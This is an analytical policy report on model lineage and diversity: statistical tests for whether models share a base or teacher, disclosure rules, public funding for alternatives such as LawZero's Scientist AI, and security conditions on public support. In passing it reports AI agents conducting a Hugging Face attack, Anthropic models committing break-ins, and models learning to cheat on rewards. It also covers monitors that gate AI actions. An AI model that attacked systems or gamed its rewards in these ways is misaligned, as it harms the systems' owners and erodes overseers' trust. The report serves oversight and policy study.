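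Developers could make safeguards harder to remove by filtering dangerous material out of the training data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) did this with text about dangerous biology for several models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models then resisted learning the material through 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of such text, although they could still use the information if it was in the prompt. Filtering suits a narrow body of dangerous knowledge, but it would be much harder to apply to hacking, which draws on the same skills as ordinary programming.

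Supporters of open release reply that closed models leak too, as Fable 5 did. According to Anthropic, a Chinese open model could do equal harm in that instance, so a particular release may add little danger on the day it appears. But the argument weakens as models grow more capable. When open models lag closed ones by a few months, defenders have time to repair software before the same capability becomes available without safeguards. If the repairs run late, nobody can take back weights that are already public.

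According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban on open-weight releases in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. The ban would have removed American models as bases for new ones but left Chinese models available to download abroad, so it would probably have increased Qwen's share.

A government could instead pay closed developers to release models that are about a year old. Open models are about four months behind closed ones, so a year-old closed model would usually be weaker than what people can already download. Releasing it would add another model lineage while creating few new dangers. The developer would give up some secrets, though, and attackers could search the old model for weaknesses that its successor still has.

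## How could anyone check that two models are independent?

A count of suppliers overstates diversity when some of them have built on the same model. Economists measure concentration with the effective number of suppliers, which is one divided by the sum of the squared market shares:

N = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

Five suppliers of equal size give an effective number of five, and five of unequal size give a lower number. The American antitrust index adds up the same squared shares, measured in percentage points, so its threshold of 1,800 corresponds to about 5.6 equal suppliers.

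Suppose five companies handle 40, 30, 15, 10 and 5% of a country's AI use, and the companies with 40, 30 and 10% have all adapted the same open-weight base model. How a regulator could check whether two of the five companies' models are independent depends on how much of this it knows.

| What the regulator knows | Shares (%) | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Company names only | 40, 30, 15, 10, 5 | 3.5 |
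| The 40% and 10% companies share a base | 50, 30, 15, 5 | 2.7 |
| The 40%, 30% and 10% companies share a base | 80, 15, 5 | 1.5 |

The calculation treats two models as either one lineage or two unrelated ones, but distillation creates cases in between. To allow for them, a regulator could add 2z·sᵢ·sⱼ to the sum of squares for each pair of suppliers, where z runs from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (same lineage). Ecologists make a similar adjustment for related species. If z is 0.5 for each pair among the three companies, the effective number is 2.1. However, there is no agreed way to measure z for AI models.

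### Cursor's undisclosed base model

In March 2026 Cursor, a coding-tool maker, launched a model called Composer 2. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) points out that Cursor had good reason to want its own model, since it competes with Anthropic and OpenAI while depending on their models. The launch announcement did not mention that Cursor had started from Moonshot AI's open-weight model Kimi K2.5.

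Within days, a developer who posts as Fynn found an internal label naming Kimi in responses from Cursor's API, according to Particle's *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot’s Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery*. Aman Sanger, a co-founder of Cursor, admitted the omission and promised to be clearer about the origins of later models. Moonshot said that Cursor had permission through a commercial partnership with the hosting company Fireworks AI. Still, a customer who kept Composer 2 as a backup for Kimi would have been relying on two models from the same lineage without knowing it.

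Only about a quarter of the computing used to make Composer 2 went into its Kimi base, a Cursor vice-president said in eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). That figure is evidence that Cursor did more than rename Kimi, but it does not show how many of Kimi's flaws survived the extra training. Cursor built Composer 2.5 from the same weights. It has published its training method but not the data it added, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

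Fynn found the connection because somebody had left a revealing name in the software. A regulator would need methods that don't depend on such a mistake.

### Comparing weights

Nobody checks the parent labels on Hugging Face, and more than 60% of the models there have no documented parent, according to earlier research cited in *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026). For open-weight models, outsiders can look for signs of the parent in the weights.

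Before pretraining, a developer fills a new model with random numbers. Each layer contains thousands of units, and their order is arbitrary because swapping two units along with their connections doesn't change the model's answers. Training changes the numbers in each unit but normally not its position, so if one model descends from another, unit 57 of the child should still resemble unit 57 of the parent.

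Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, turned this into a statistical test:

1. Take the same layer from both models and write out each unit's weights as a list of numbers.
2. Measure how similar every unit in one model is to every unit in the other.
3. Find the one-to-one pairing of units with the highest total similarity.
4. Calculate how well the pairing preserves the original order, as r = 1 − 6Σd² / (h(h² − 1)), where h is the number of units and d is the distance between a unit's position and its partner's.
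5. Work out how often a random shuffle would give an r at least that high, and combine the results for all layers.

A model and its copy have a correlation (r) of one, and two unrelated models have an r close to zero. Each feed-forward layer of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model has 11,008 hidden units, so chance would rarely produce an r above 0.03.

The researchers ran the test on all 210 pairs among 21 models of this design, and it identified all 69 related pairs. One of the related models was Llemma, whose makers had trained it on a further 750 billion tokens, 37.5% as many as Llama 2 was trained on. The researchers also pretrained two OLMo models on the same data from different random starts, and the test correctly classified them as independent.

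As that last result shows, Zhu and colleagues count two models as independent if they began from separate random numbers, even if both were trained on identical text or one was trained on the other's answers. In the joint-failure formula, the test can confirm n but gives little information about b. It also cannot distinguish a parent and child model from two siblings.

A seller who wanted to hide a model's origin could rearrange its weights without changing its answers. Zhu and colleagues have a second version of their test that withstands this by comparing the models' internal activity, but it no longer gives exact probabilities. Bin Adil and Aamir concede that large enough retraining would defeat their tool, though the expense would remove much of the reason to start from somebody else's model.

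Their tool, modelDNA, is better suited to screening large numbers of models. For a 15-gigabyte model, it samples 100 to 300 megabytes and compares them with 37 known base models in about two minutes. In a trial, it found the right parent for all 13 derived models and gave no false alarms in 107 comparisons between unrelated ones. With so few cases, the true false-alarm rate could still be nearly 3%. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) also argues that existing methods based on weights can fail in many comparisons of this kind.

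A similarity score means little until someone has measured unrelated models in the same way. In July 2025 an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between part of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and part of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Huawei denied copying. Unrelated pairs usually score between 0.3 and 0.7 on that measure, so 0.927 was suspicious. In the South Korean dispute over Upstage's model, the similarity was 96.8% on a different measure, but that was close to what unrelated models could produce. The Pangu analysis later disappeared from the web, and Bin Adil and Aamir complain that no neutral party could repeat it.

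### Testing a model through its answers

The leading developers keep their models' weights private, so outsiders can only send questions and study the replies. The simplest method is to measure how often two models continue a text with the same word. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) sent random prompts to a suspect model, its possible parent and a set of unrelated control models. They concluded that the suspect descended from the parent only if those two agreed significantly more often than the suspect agreed with any control.

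Trials on more than 600 small models found 80 to 90% of the real family links, and 90 to 95% of the links they reported were real. Sending more prompts revealed more true links but also produced more false ones, because some unrelated models resemble each other slightly. The choice of controls mattered even more. With only four controls picked at random from a varied collection, fewer than 10% of the reported links were real.

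Counting agreements has a more basic problem. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* that models trained separately on similar data can behave more alike than a model and its descendant. A better test looks for behaviour that only one family shows.

*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) looks for unusual mistakes, much as scholars trace medieval manuscripts by the errors that scribes copied along with the text. The researchers start with 3,000 multiple-choice questions and keep those that the source model gets wrong, with the same wrong answer whatever the order of the options. They drop questions on which an unrelated model makes the same mistake.

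They then ask the suspect model the 40 most distinctive questions and count how often it repeats the source model's mistakes. In one example, a fine-tuned version of a Qwen model matched 39 of the original's 40 answers, while a separately pretrained Qwen model matched only 10.

Across 770 pairs of models, the method found 87.8% of the related pairs while wrongly flagging 1% of the unrelated ones. Four older methods found between 7% and 19% of the related pairs at the same false alarm rate. When the researchers sent every model plain text without chat formatting, the older methods did much better, and the best found about 82%. An auditor can therefore make a sound test much less accurate by formatting the queries differently for the two models.

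Even with a false-alarm rate of 1%, a large share of accusations can be false if few of the models compared are related. Suppose a regulator compares 1,000 pairs of products and base models, of which 20 are related. It would find about 18 of the 20 and wrongly flag about 10 others, so more than a third of its accusations would be false. Zhang and colleagues warn against using their scores as the sole basis for enforcement.

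Their largest model had 14 billion parameters, and Nikolić and colleagues tested none above 4 billion. Frontier models answer most such questions correctly, which would leave fewer distinctive mistakes to compare. Both teams also assumed that the seller was not trying to evade the test. A seller who recognised the questions could change the answers, though keeping the questions secret would make this harder.

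A test by Kuditipudi and colleagues gives firmer proof but needs the developer's help. Models remember text from late in training slightly better than text from early on. If the developer shuffled the data at random, only a descendant of that training run should tend to assign higher probability to the later passages. The researchers measured the probability that more than 40 fine-tuned models assigned to each passage and compared the results with the order of training. In all but six cases, the probability of such a close match arising by chance was at most about one in 100 million. The test also works with a random sample of the training record, so a developer would have to show an auditor only part of it.

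Buyers also need to know that a supplier still runs the model they tested. A reseller could answer the first few messages with the model the customer paid for and pass the rest to a cheaper one. Tian (2026), in *Contagious Fingerprints*, found that a model that takes over a conversation picks up the style of the model before it. When DeepSeek replaced Claude Sonnet partway through, detection by a text classifier fell from 0.97 to 0.72. Some other tests wrongly flagged honest suppliers in long conversations. Tian's own method caught 81% of substitutions after checking four turns, with false alarms in 5.6% of honest sessions.

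### Detecting distillation

Comparing weights cannot reveal distillation. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, found it very hard to identify a teacher from the student alone, but much easier when they also had an earlier version of the student.

To identify the teacher model whose answers a student model was trained on, researchers can collect answers from each possible teacher and measure the probabilities that earlier and later versions of the student give to the words in each answer. If one teacher's answers have become much more probable in the later version and the others' have not, that teacher is the likely source. In a controlled trial with 19 students and four candidates, this method identified the right teacher every time. Without the earlier version, the same measure identified the right teacher in 29% of cases for one teacher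 and never for the other two.

The trial covered students with a single teacher, and a developer that mixed the answers of several models would be harder to catch. Among real products, the best match for Alibaba's QwQ-32B was DeepSeek's R1. DeepSeek had fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen models on R1's answers, so each company may have influenced the other's models. One of the researchers works at OpenAI, which has accused DeepSeek of distilling its models, but the team has published its code for others to check.

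### What a lineage disclosure would contain

A developer knows many things that no test can recover. A useful disclosure would cover at least the following.

| Item | What two models could share through it | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Base model and version | Anything learned in pretraining | Usually with the weights, less reliably without |
| Sources of training text | Gaps and errors in that text | Rarely |
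| Synthetic training data, and the models that wrote it | Mistakes and habits in those models' writing | Sometimes, if an earlier version exists |
| Teachers used in distillation, and models used as graders | Ways of reasoning, including cheating | Sometimes for teachers, hardly ever for graders |
| Contractors who write examples or rate answers | The same instructions and tastes | No |

Shared contractors are an easily overlooked link between rival developers' models. Developers often buy example answers and ratings from the same specialist companies, whose staff may bring similar habits to each job. Google and OpenAI, for example, were both customers of Scale AI, and reportedly cut back their work with it after Meta bought 49% of the company in 2025.

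### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act requires more of this disclosure than other laws do. Developers of general-purpose models must keep up-to-date documentation, which regulators can request, and publish a summary of their training data. Under the Commission's template for the summary, developers must name any general-purpose model they modified and any models on the market that they used to generate synthetic data. The template does not cover contractors.

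A company that adapts someone else's model has these duties only if the change is large. The European Commission's *General FAQ* puts the threshold at one-third of the computing used to train the original. The law firm Freshfields explains that a company that does not know how much computing the original used, and cannot estimate it, applies fixed amounts instead. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, a company over the threshold has to document only its own additions, but the duties are stricter for the most powerful models.

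If a quarter of Composer 2's computing came from Kimi, Cursor added three times the computing used for the base, which is nine times the threshold, so the guidelines would count Cursor as the provider of a new model. A company that added only 30% to Kimi would not qualify, even if it sold the result under its own name. Both products would still descend from Kimi. Llemma, at 37.5%, would be just over the threshold if computing rose in step with training text, yet Zhu and colleagues easily traced it to Llama 2. The threshold is a reasonable way to decide who is responsible for a model, but a regulator could not use it to count lineages.

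California's law on training-data transparency took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their datasets, including the sources or owners. It covers companies that fine-tune a model as well as those that pretrain one. Developers must state whether they used synthetic data but not which model generated it, and the law does not directly require them to name the base model. xAI sued to block the law in December 2025, arguing that it forces companies to give up trade secrets.

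An AI bill of materials would suit this purpose better. Software companies already publish lists of the components in their products so customers can quickly check whether a newly discovered flaw affects them. The two main formats for these lists, SPDX and CycloneDX, now have fields for AI models and datasets and can record that one component was derived from another. Companies mostly fill in these fields voluntarily. American agencies could require this information in the documents they already request from sellers of language models.

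### Secrecy and confidential filing

Developers have good reasons to keep some of this private. The mix of data sources is a large part of what makes one model better than another. Publishing a list of the sources and their proportions could also reduce diversity, because rivals would copy the most successful mix. Attackers could use the list to plant harmful text on websites that they know a developer will collect.

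The case for hiding the name of a base model is much weaker. Hiding it does little to stop attackers from downloading an open-weight model and practising on it, because they can identify the model with the same tests a regulator would use and lose little if they guess wrong. Fynn took only days to identify Kimi. Hiding the name mostly keeps customers from learning what they have bought. A sensible rule would make sellers publish the base model's name and file the rest confidentially.

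American drug regulation shows how that could work. A company that makes an ingredient can file its manufacturing details with the Food and Drug Administration in a "drug master file". Other companies can then cite the file in their own applications without seeing it. An AI data contractor could likewise file once, and each developer that hired it would cite the filing. The regulator could then publish the effective number of lineages in hospitals or tax offices without revealing any company's methods.

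An archive of every developer's secrets would be a target for spies. Developers could reduce this risk by keeping their training records themselves and filing only a cryptographic hash of each, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the record. In a dispute, an inspector could ask for the record, check it against the hash and run the training-order test on the suspect product.

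Developers will be least willing to disclose distillation. A company that trained on a rival's answers may have broken the rival's terms of service, and an honest filing would be a written admission. Lawmakers could bar the regulator from sharing filings with competitors or using them in contract disputes, though rivals would resent this. Without that protection, many developers would probably leave the entry blank, and current tests could rarely prove that they had used distillation.

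## Can public funding produce frontier AI of a different kind?

A regulator that finds two suppliers' models are closely related can warn buyers, but it cannot offer them an unrelated model. A government could fund one to try to lower b, the share of failures with a common cause.

### What frontier models have in common

Nearly all leading language models use the transformer network, pretraining on next-token prediction, and reinforcement learning. In a transformer, each layer compares every token with the tokens before it and mixes in information from the relevant ones. This process, called attention, lets the model use a detail from thousands of words back, but the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length.

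Designers can change the network, the pretraining exercise or the reinforcement learning separately. State-space models such as Mamba replace attention with a memory of fixed size. In the simplest version, the memory after token t is

h_t = A h_{t−1} + B x_t

where x_t is the list of numbers representing the token, and A and B are matrices that control what the memory keeps and adds. The cost grows only in proportion to the length of the text. Mamba still learns by predicting the next token.

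Diffusion language models usually keep the transformer architecture but are trained on a different task. Developers hide words at random throughout a passage, and the model learns to restore them from the words on both sides. To write an answer, the model starts with blanks and fills them in over several passes.

Either kind of model can go through the same reinforcement learning as a transformer, and might learn the same undesirable behaviors from it. Some researchers want to change that stage of training as well, or to build systems with no goals.

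| Approach | Network | What training rewards | Pursues goals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's frontier models | Transformer | Predicting the next token, then high scores | Yes, including some that nobody intended |
| State-space models | Fixed-size memory | Usually the same | Same as above |
| Diffusion language models | Usually a transformer | Restoring hidden words, sometimes then high scores | Depends on later training |
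| World models (AMI Labs) | Encoder and predictor | Predicting a summary of what happens next | Yes, goals that a person sets |
| Scientist AI (LawZero) | Neural network with an explicit reasoning step | Matching the probabilities that the evidence supports | Designed not to |

### Do different designs fail differently?

*Partial Success in Closing the Gap Between Human and Machine Vision* (Geirhos and colleagues, 2021) compared the errors of people and dozens of image-recognition models. It measured how much more often two observers were right or wrong on the same pictures than their accuracies would predict. Most of the models made errors similar to each other's, even when their training methods differed a lot, and these errors differed from people's. Training on much more data often brought the models' errors closer to people's.

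In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung and colleagues compared the internal representations of 78 vision models. They listed the pictures that each model represented as most similar to a given picture, then measured how much the lists overlapped. More capable models had more similar lists. The researchers also compared image models with language models given only the captions. The overlap grew as the language models improved, but it reached only about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the researchers left open whether that is a lot.

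Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, isolated the effect of network design more cleanly. They compared a small transformer and a small Mamba model pretrained on the same public text, breaking down each model's internal activity into separate features. Most features in one model had a close counterpart in the other. This suggests that a government that funded a new network design but trained it on the usual text would get much the same model.

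Mahmood, Mahmood and van Dijk (2021) altered images slightly to fool one classifier and then showed them to another. Images designed to fool an older kind of network often failed to fool a transformer, and vice versa. Using two different kinds of network together therefore gave some protection, although an attacker who could see inside both could fool both.

The other experiment, in *Large Language Diffusion Models* (Nie, Zhu et al., 2025), gave GPT-4o and a diffusion model, LLaDA, lines from famous Chinese poems and asked for the next or previous line. GPT-4o got 83% of the next lines right but only 34% of the previous ones, while LLaDA got 52% and 46%. LLaDA was weaker overall but better at producing the previous line, a task that next-token training gives little practice in.

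These experiments measured recognition, memory and internal structure rather than models' aims. I would give the poem result the most weight as a guide to misalignment, because the related weakness shrank when the researchers changed the training exercise. OpenAI traced much of the Hugging Face incident to what its reinforcement learning rewarded, and a Mamba model trained on the same rewards would probably learn to cheat too. Public money for diversity should therefore go to new training signals before new network architectures.

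### Britain's cancelled model programme

The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) came close to funding a different kind of AI system. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme set out to combine AI with mathematical proof. For example, an AI system would propose a way to balance a power grid, and a small, trusted program would check a proof that the proposal met stated safety limits.

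In 2025 ARIA invited bids from teams to build the machine-learning part, with a budget of £18 million, according to DevelopmentAid's *Safeguarded AI Programme* (2025). It cancelled the competition that November, before choosing a winner. David Dalrymple, who ran the programme, wrote in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every frontier model of the past year had been more capable than he expected. He thought ordinary models would soon have most of the skills he had planned to pay for, and he had already expected to reject all the bidders.

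ARIA later dropped the next round of trials on physical systems too. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme now builds open-source tools that let large groups of AI agents write software and proofs that it is correct, mainly for cybersecurity.

The decision made sense for a programme that needed capable AI from any source, but it was a loss for diversity, since the tools will now depend on the leaders' models. But a proof checker, unlike a language model, follows fixed logical rules and learns nothing from internet text, so it cannot pick up a model's blind spots. However, it can only check that software meets its written specification. If engineers forget to include a danger in the specification, the checker will approve software that does not guard against it.

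### LawZero and an AI without goals

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, founded the non-profit LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 with $30 million, enough for about 18 months. On September 16, 2026, Canada and Germany promised it up to C$300 million (roughly US$210 million). Canada's share is C$150 million and Germany's is €100 million (TVN24, *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI*). LawZero plans to spend the money on researchers, a Berlin office and its own computing centre in Canada (LawZero, 2026).

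Bengio believes that misalignment begins when a model imitates people, who have goals, and grows when training rewards it for pleasing them. His alternative, Scientist AI, would only estimate how likely statements are to be true. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes how it would work.

First, software would relabel the training text. If a website says that a drug works, the dataset records that the website claimed it. The system looks for possible explanations of the claim, including that the drug works. It can therefore learn from what people write without learning to imitate them. Training pushes the system's answers toward the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that a perfect reasoner would reach from the same data and starting assumptions. Developers fix the training data in advance and may not favour one version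 of the system over another because of what its answers led people to do.

Separate code, which people can inspect, would handle any action. Before releasing an answer or letting another AI act, this code would get the system's estimate of how likely harm is. It would block any action that raised the probability of harm, compared with doing nothing, by more than a set amount.

The main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous system:

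P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

Bengio and colleagues group all possible systems by how far their answers are from the ideal. R is the largest share of dangerous systems in any group before training, and C is the most by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous system would be at most one in a million. The researchers expect R to be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated false answers, and C to be small because nothing in the training rewards such coordination.

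C is the difficult part because training routinely finds networks that would almost never arise by chance, so a tiny R is not very reassuring unless C is also small. The argument that C is small depends on the relabelling, for which Bengio and colleagues give requirements but no finished method. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, and LawZero has proposed experiments to test them.

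The theorem also covers only hidden goals, not honest mistakes caused by missing data. Agents built around the system and groups of interacting systems are left to later work. If Scientist AI learned from the same text as other models, it could still share their factual errors.

LawZero hopes to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that the first use would be to monitor other companies' models, such as Claude and Gemini, and block harmful actions.

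### What private investors are funding

Private investors have put more money into unusual designs than governments have. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, raised $1.03 billion for Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI Labs), a Paris company (Bloomberg, *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding*, 2026). That is about five times what Canada and Germany promised LawZero. Sacra's *AMI Labs* lists a fund of Bpifrance, the French state investment bank, among the investors, so the round may include a little public money.

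LeCun thinks that language models cannot lead to human-like intelligence, and AMI is building world models, which learn from video and other sensor data. An encoder E turns a scene x and a later scene y into lists of numbers, and a predictor P tries to work out the second list from the first. Training reduces the gap

|P(E(x)) − E(y)|²

The encoder can leave out unpredictable details, such as the movement of each leaf on a tree. Designers have to prevent it from giving every scene the same numbers, which would make the gap zero and the model useless.

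The system predicts the results of many possible actions and picks the ones that bring it closest to a goal. LeCun's former colleagues at Meta tested this in 2025 with a model named V-JEPA 2, which they trained on more than a million hours of video and then on 62 hours of robot recordings. It could direct robot arms to pick up and place objects in laboratories that were not in its training data. AMI was still doing research in September and had announced no products or timetable, according to a TechCrunch report summarised in the Saudi newspaper Okaz.

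LeCun claims in VentureBeat's *Three ways AI is learning to understand the physical world* that such systems can only pursue the goals people give them. If so, they would avoid the unintended goals that worry Bengio, but a badly chosen goal would be more dangerous. For example, a system told to maximise a test score might cheat in the way seen in the Hugging Face incident.

Safe Superintelligence has $8 billion, far more than AMI. It says it plans to build one product, a safe superintelligence, but it has disclosed little about its method, so outsiders cannot judge whether it would add a different kind of AI or another transformer with a different owner.

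Investors back these companies because a new design might beat the current one. They have much less reason to fund a design whose only advantage is that it fails in different situations from existing models, since most of that benefit would go to people who never buy the product. An AI that only estimates probabilities may also be harder to sell than an agent that carries out tasks. Public money therefore adds most where making a design safer means giving up something customers want, which is truer of Scientist AI than of AMI.

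### What the hedge is worth

Let q be the chance that the dominant approach has a serious flaw shared by all the leading models, and r the chance that, if so, the alternative is usable and lacks the flaw. The alternative then matters with probability q × r. If q is 0.1 and r is 0.05, that is 0.5%, or one in 200.

The value of public funding depends on how much it raises r. If C$300 million raised r from 5% to 6%, the chance that the alternative matters would rise by one in 1,000. The spending would then break even if the alternative, when needed, prevented about US$210 billion of damage, less than 1% of America's annual output. If the money raised r by only a tenth of a percentage point, the alternative would have to prevent US$2.1 trillion. Both amounts are plausible estimates of the damage if every leading model failed, but nobody has a reliable estimate of q or r.

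We can split r into the chance that the alternative is usable and the chance that a usable alternative lacks the flaw. The numbers below are guesses that show how the two trade off.

| Alternative | Usable | Lacks the flaw, if usable | r | q × r, if q is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another company using the usual recipe | 80% | 2% | 1.6% | 0.16% |
| New network, usual training | 40% | 5% | 2% | 0.2% |
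| New training signal, small budget | 5% | 50% | 2.5% | 0.25% |
| New training signal, large budget | 20% | 50% | 10% | 1% |

More computing power helps most when a design is very different but barely usable. Bengio hopes to show at low cost that his method works, then persuade governments, donors or companies to pay for training at frontier scale. He told The Guardian that a monitor must be at least as smart as the agent it watches, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. If he is right, the Canadian and German money is only a start, since it would cover about 2% of a $10 billion training run.

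Bengio also said that LawZero would use open-source models in its training, which is a sensible way to save money on a prototype. But if the finished Scientist AI were built on Qwen or Llama, it could inherit a flaw from that model's pretraining, and r would fall. Funders could first pay for a prototype built on an open-source model, then for a separate pretraining run if the prototype works.

The alternative also has to be ready in time, and someone has to notice the flaw before switching to it. An AI kept in reserve cannot help detect the flaw, but one that monitors other models every day might, which is a good reason for LawZero to start with monitoring.

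### Why the alternatives trail

Alternative designs may trail because they get little computing power or because they work less well. Small-scale results favour the first explanation. Abu Dhabi's government research institute trained Falcon Mamba, a state-space model with 7 billion parameters, and reported in 2024 that the model beat Meta's similar-sized Llama 3.1 on a set of standard tests. Before fine-tuning, LLaDA performed about as well as a Llama 3 model of the same size. Existing chips and software also suit transformers especially well, which Sara Hooker called "the hardware lottery" in a 2020 essay of that name.

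On the other hand, the leading companies would save billions with a cheaper design, and they have the staff to test one. Nvidia and IBM have released models that combine state-space layers with some attention layers, which suggests that pure state-space models have some drawback.

A public funder could find out which explanation is right for less than the price of a frontier model. It could train a new design with 0.03%, 0.1%, 0.3% and 1% of the computing used in a frontier run, and compare each result with a transformer trained on the same data. If the gap between the two designs stayed constant or shrank as the models grew, more computing would be worth buying. If a frontier run cost $10 billion, the four runs would cost about $143 million in total. ARIA's £18 million would have paid for only the smaller ones.

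### Faster progress and takeovers

Public money for alternatives could also speed up AI in general. LawZero expects Scientist AI to accelerate scientific discovery, and Bengio and colleagues accept that others could build it into an agent. Anyone with access could ask it which action was most likely to achieve some aim, carry it out, and ask again. In Britain, Dalrymple expects frontier companies to train their next models with ARIA's tools. This could reduce reward hacking while making the models more capable, because proofs must hold in every case and so are harder to cheat on than ordinary tests.

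At current budgets, public funding probably has a negligible effect on the leading developers' pace, given what they already spend. It would matter if one of these methods turned out to be much cheaper than the usual one, because many more developers could then build powerful systems.

A larger company could also buy a successful alternative. *AMD acquires startup cofounded by 'godmother of AI' Fei-Fei Li* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that the chip maker AMD agreed in September 2026 to buy World Labs, a start-up that builds three-dimensional world models, for $8.2 billion. World Labs co-founder Fei-Fei Li will become AMD's chief scientist. The two companies expect to complete the deal by the end of the year and say the team will continue its model research, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD acquires AI legend Fei-Fei Li's World Labs for $8.2 billion*. World Labs had private investors and AMD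 is not a frontier developer, so the deal does not show that leading developers buy public projects, but it does show the prices a public funder would have to compete with to keep a good team.

LawZero became a non-profit partly to protect itself from market and government pressure, as BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* notes, although it now depends on two governments for much of its money. Non-profit status makes a takeover harder, but it does not stop rivals from hiring the researchers or copying published work. If every leading developer adopted Scientist AI, they might remove today's shared flaw but then share any flaw in the new design. They are more likely to adopt only the parts that improve their products. A funder can at least require its grantees to deposit their code, data and training records with a public institution, so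 another team could continue the work if the first one left.

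## Should new entrants have to meet safety and security conditions to get public support?

When a government funds a new developer's training run, it also creates another place where a thief could steal a dangerous model or an agent could escape from a test. An additional model lineage makes it less likely that every model fails at once but more likely that at least one fails.

Suppose each of three developers has a 2% chance per year of having its weights stolen. The chance of at least one theft in a year is 1 − 0.98³, or 5.9%. A fourth developer with equally good security raises this to 7.8%, and a fourth with a 10% chance of theft raises it to 15.3%. The benefit may be small. When 10% of failures had a shared cause, a fourth lineage cut the risk of joint failure only from 1.07% to 1.01%. These are chances of different harms, so they can't simply be subtracted. Still, an entrant that copies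 the usual training methods and protects its weights poorly could easily do more harm than good.

Established developers can be careless too. OpenAI's agents carried out the Hugging Face attack, and Forlini (2026) notes in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that Anthropic then confirmed three break-ins by its own models. Still, a company with little money has fewer ways to buy safety, even though money does not guarantee it.

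### Conditions on land and computing

In January 2025 President Biden told the Defense and Energy departments to each look for at least three federal sites to lease for frontier AI data centres. Developers would pay market rent and all building costs, so public support consisted of land and help with permits.

The Federal Register's *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025) required leaseholders to follow federal standards for cyber, supply-chain and physical security, which explicitly covered model weights. Leaseholders also had to report their investors and let the government's AI Safety Institute help evaluate models that anyone developed or ran at the site. To help smaller companies, the order told agencies to choose at least one bid from a group of small or medium-sized organisations, if a qualified group applied, and required leaseholders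 to plan to offer spare computing to start-ups on equal terms. Many of these terms applied only as far as officials thought they served the national interest.

President Trump revoked the order on July 23, 2025, three weeks after the deadline for choosing winners. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025) criticized its "DEI and climate requirements" (DEI stands for diversity, equity and inclusion). The order did require new clean power, but revoking it also removed the security and evaluation terms.

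Its replacement, the White House's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), offers more support with fewer conditions. Projects can get loans, grants, tax incentives and federal land if, for example, the sponsor has committed at least $500 million or the site needs more than 100 megawatts of power. It has no terms on protecting weights or testing models, and it reserves no place for small companies, although agencies can approve smaller projects one by one. The January 2025 terms are a useful draft of what a government could write into a lease, but nobody ever trained a model under them, so there is no record of how well they work.

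Public computing programmes for researchers have mostly attached conditions unrelated to safety and security. The US National AI Research Resource and the UK AI Research Resource mainly serve academics and small companies and choose projects largely on merit. In 2024 the European Union gave four start-ups 8 million hours of supercomputer time and expected them to publish their findings or release their models for non-commercial use. Requiring openness is sensible when a model is well behind the frontier, but it would be reckless for a model capable of hacking into a power company.

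### A voluntary framework with a secret threshold

Trump addressed the subject again on June 2, 2026, in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government up to 30 days' access before they release such a model to other trusted partners. The order states that nothing in this part authorises a mandatory licence.

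This threshold depends on what a model can do, so it could apply to a start-up with no customers. Developers cannot opt out of the NSA's assessment, according to Breaking Defense (2026). But a start-up cannot budget for a threshold it cannot see. Forlini reports that the White House planned to show the framework only to a select group, though some smaller companies attended a meeting to review it in August. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part or if 30 days is too short to find the risks.

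Officials could put the same tests into a grant or a lease without creating a licence, because a developer can always turn down the support. This is also the main weakness of such conditions, since they do not bind a neolab that does not need government support, such as Safe Superintelligence with its $8 billion.

### Thresholds that leave entrants out

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, puts its heaviest duties on developers that have used more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model and earn more than $500 million a year. Smaller frontier developers have lighter duties, such as reporting serious incidents. Utah's HB 286 used the same two thresholds, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), and died in the state senate after the White House opposed it.

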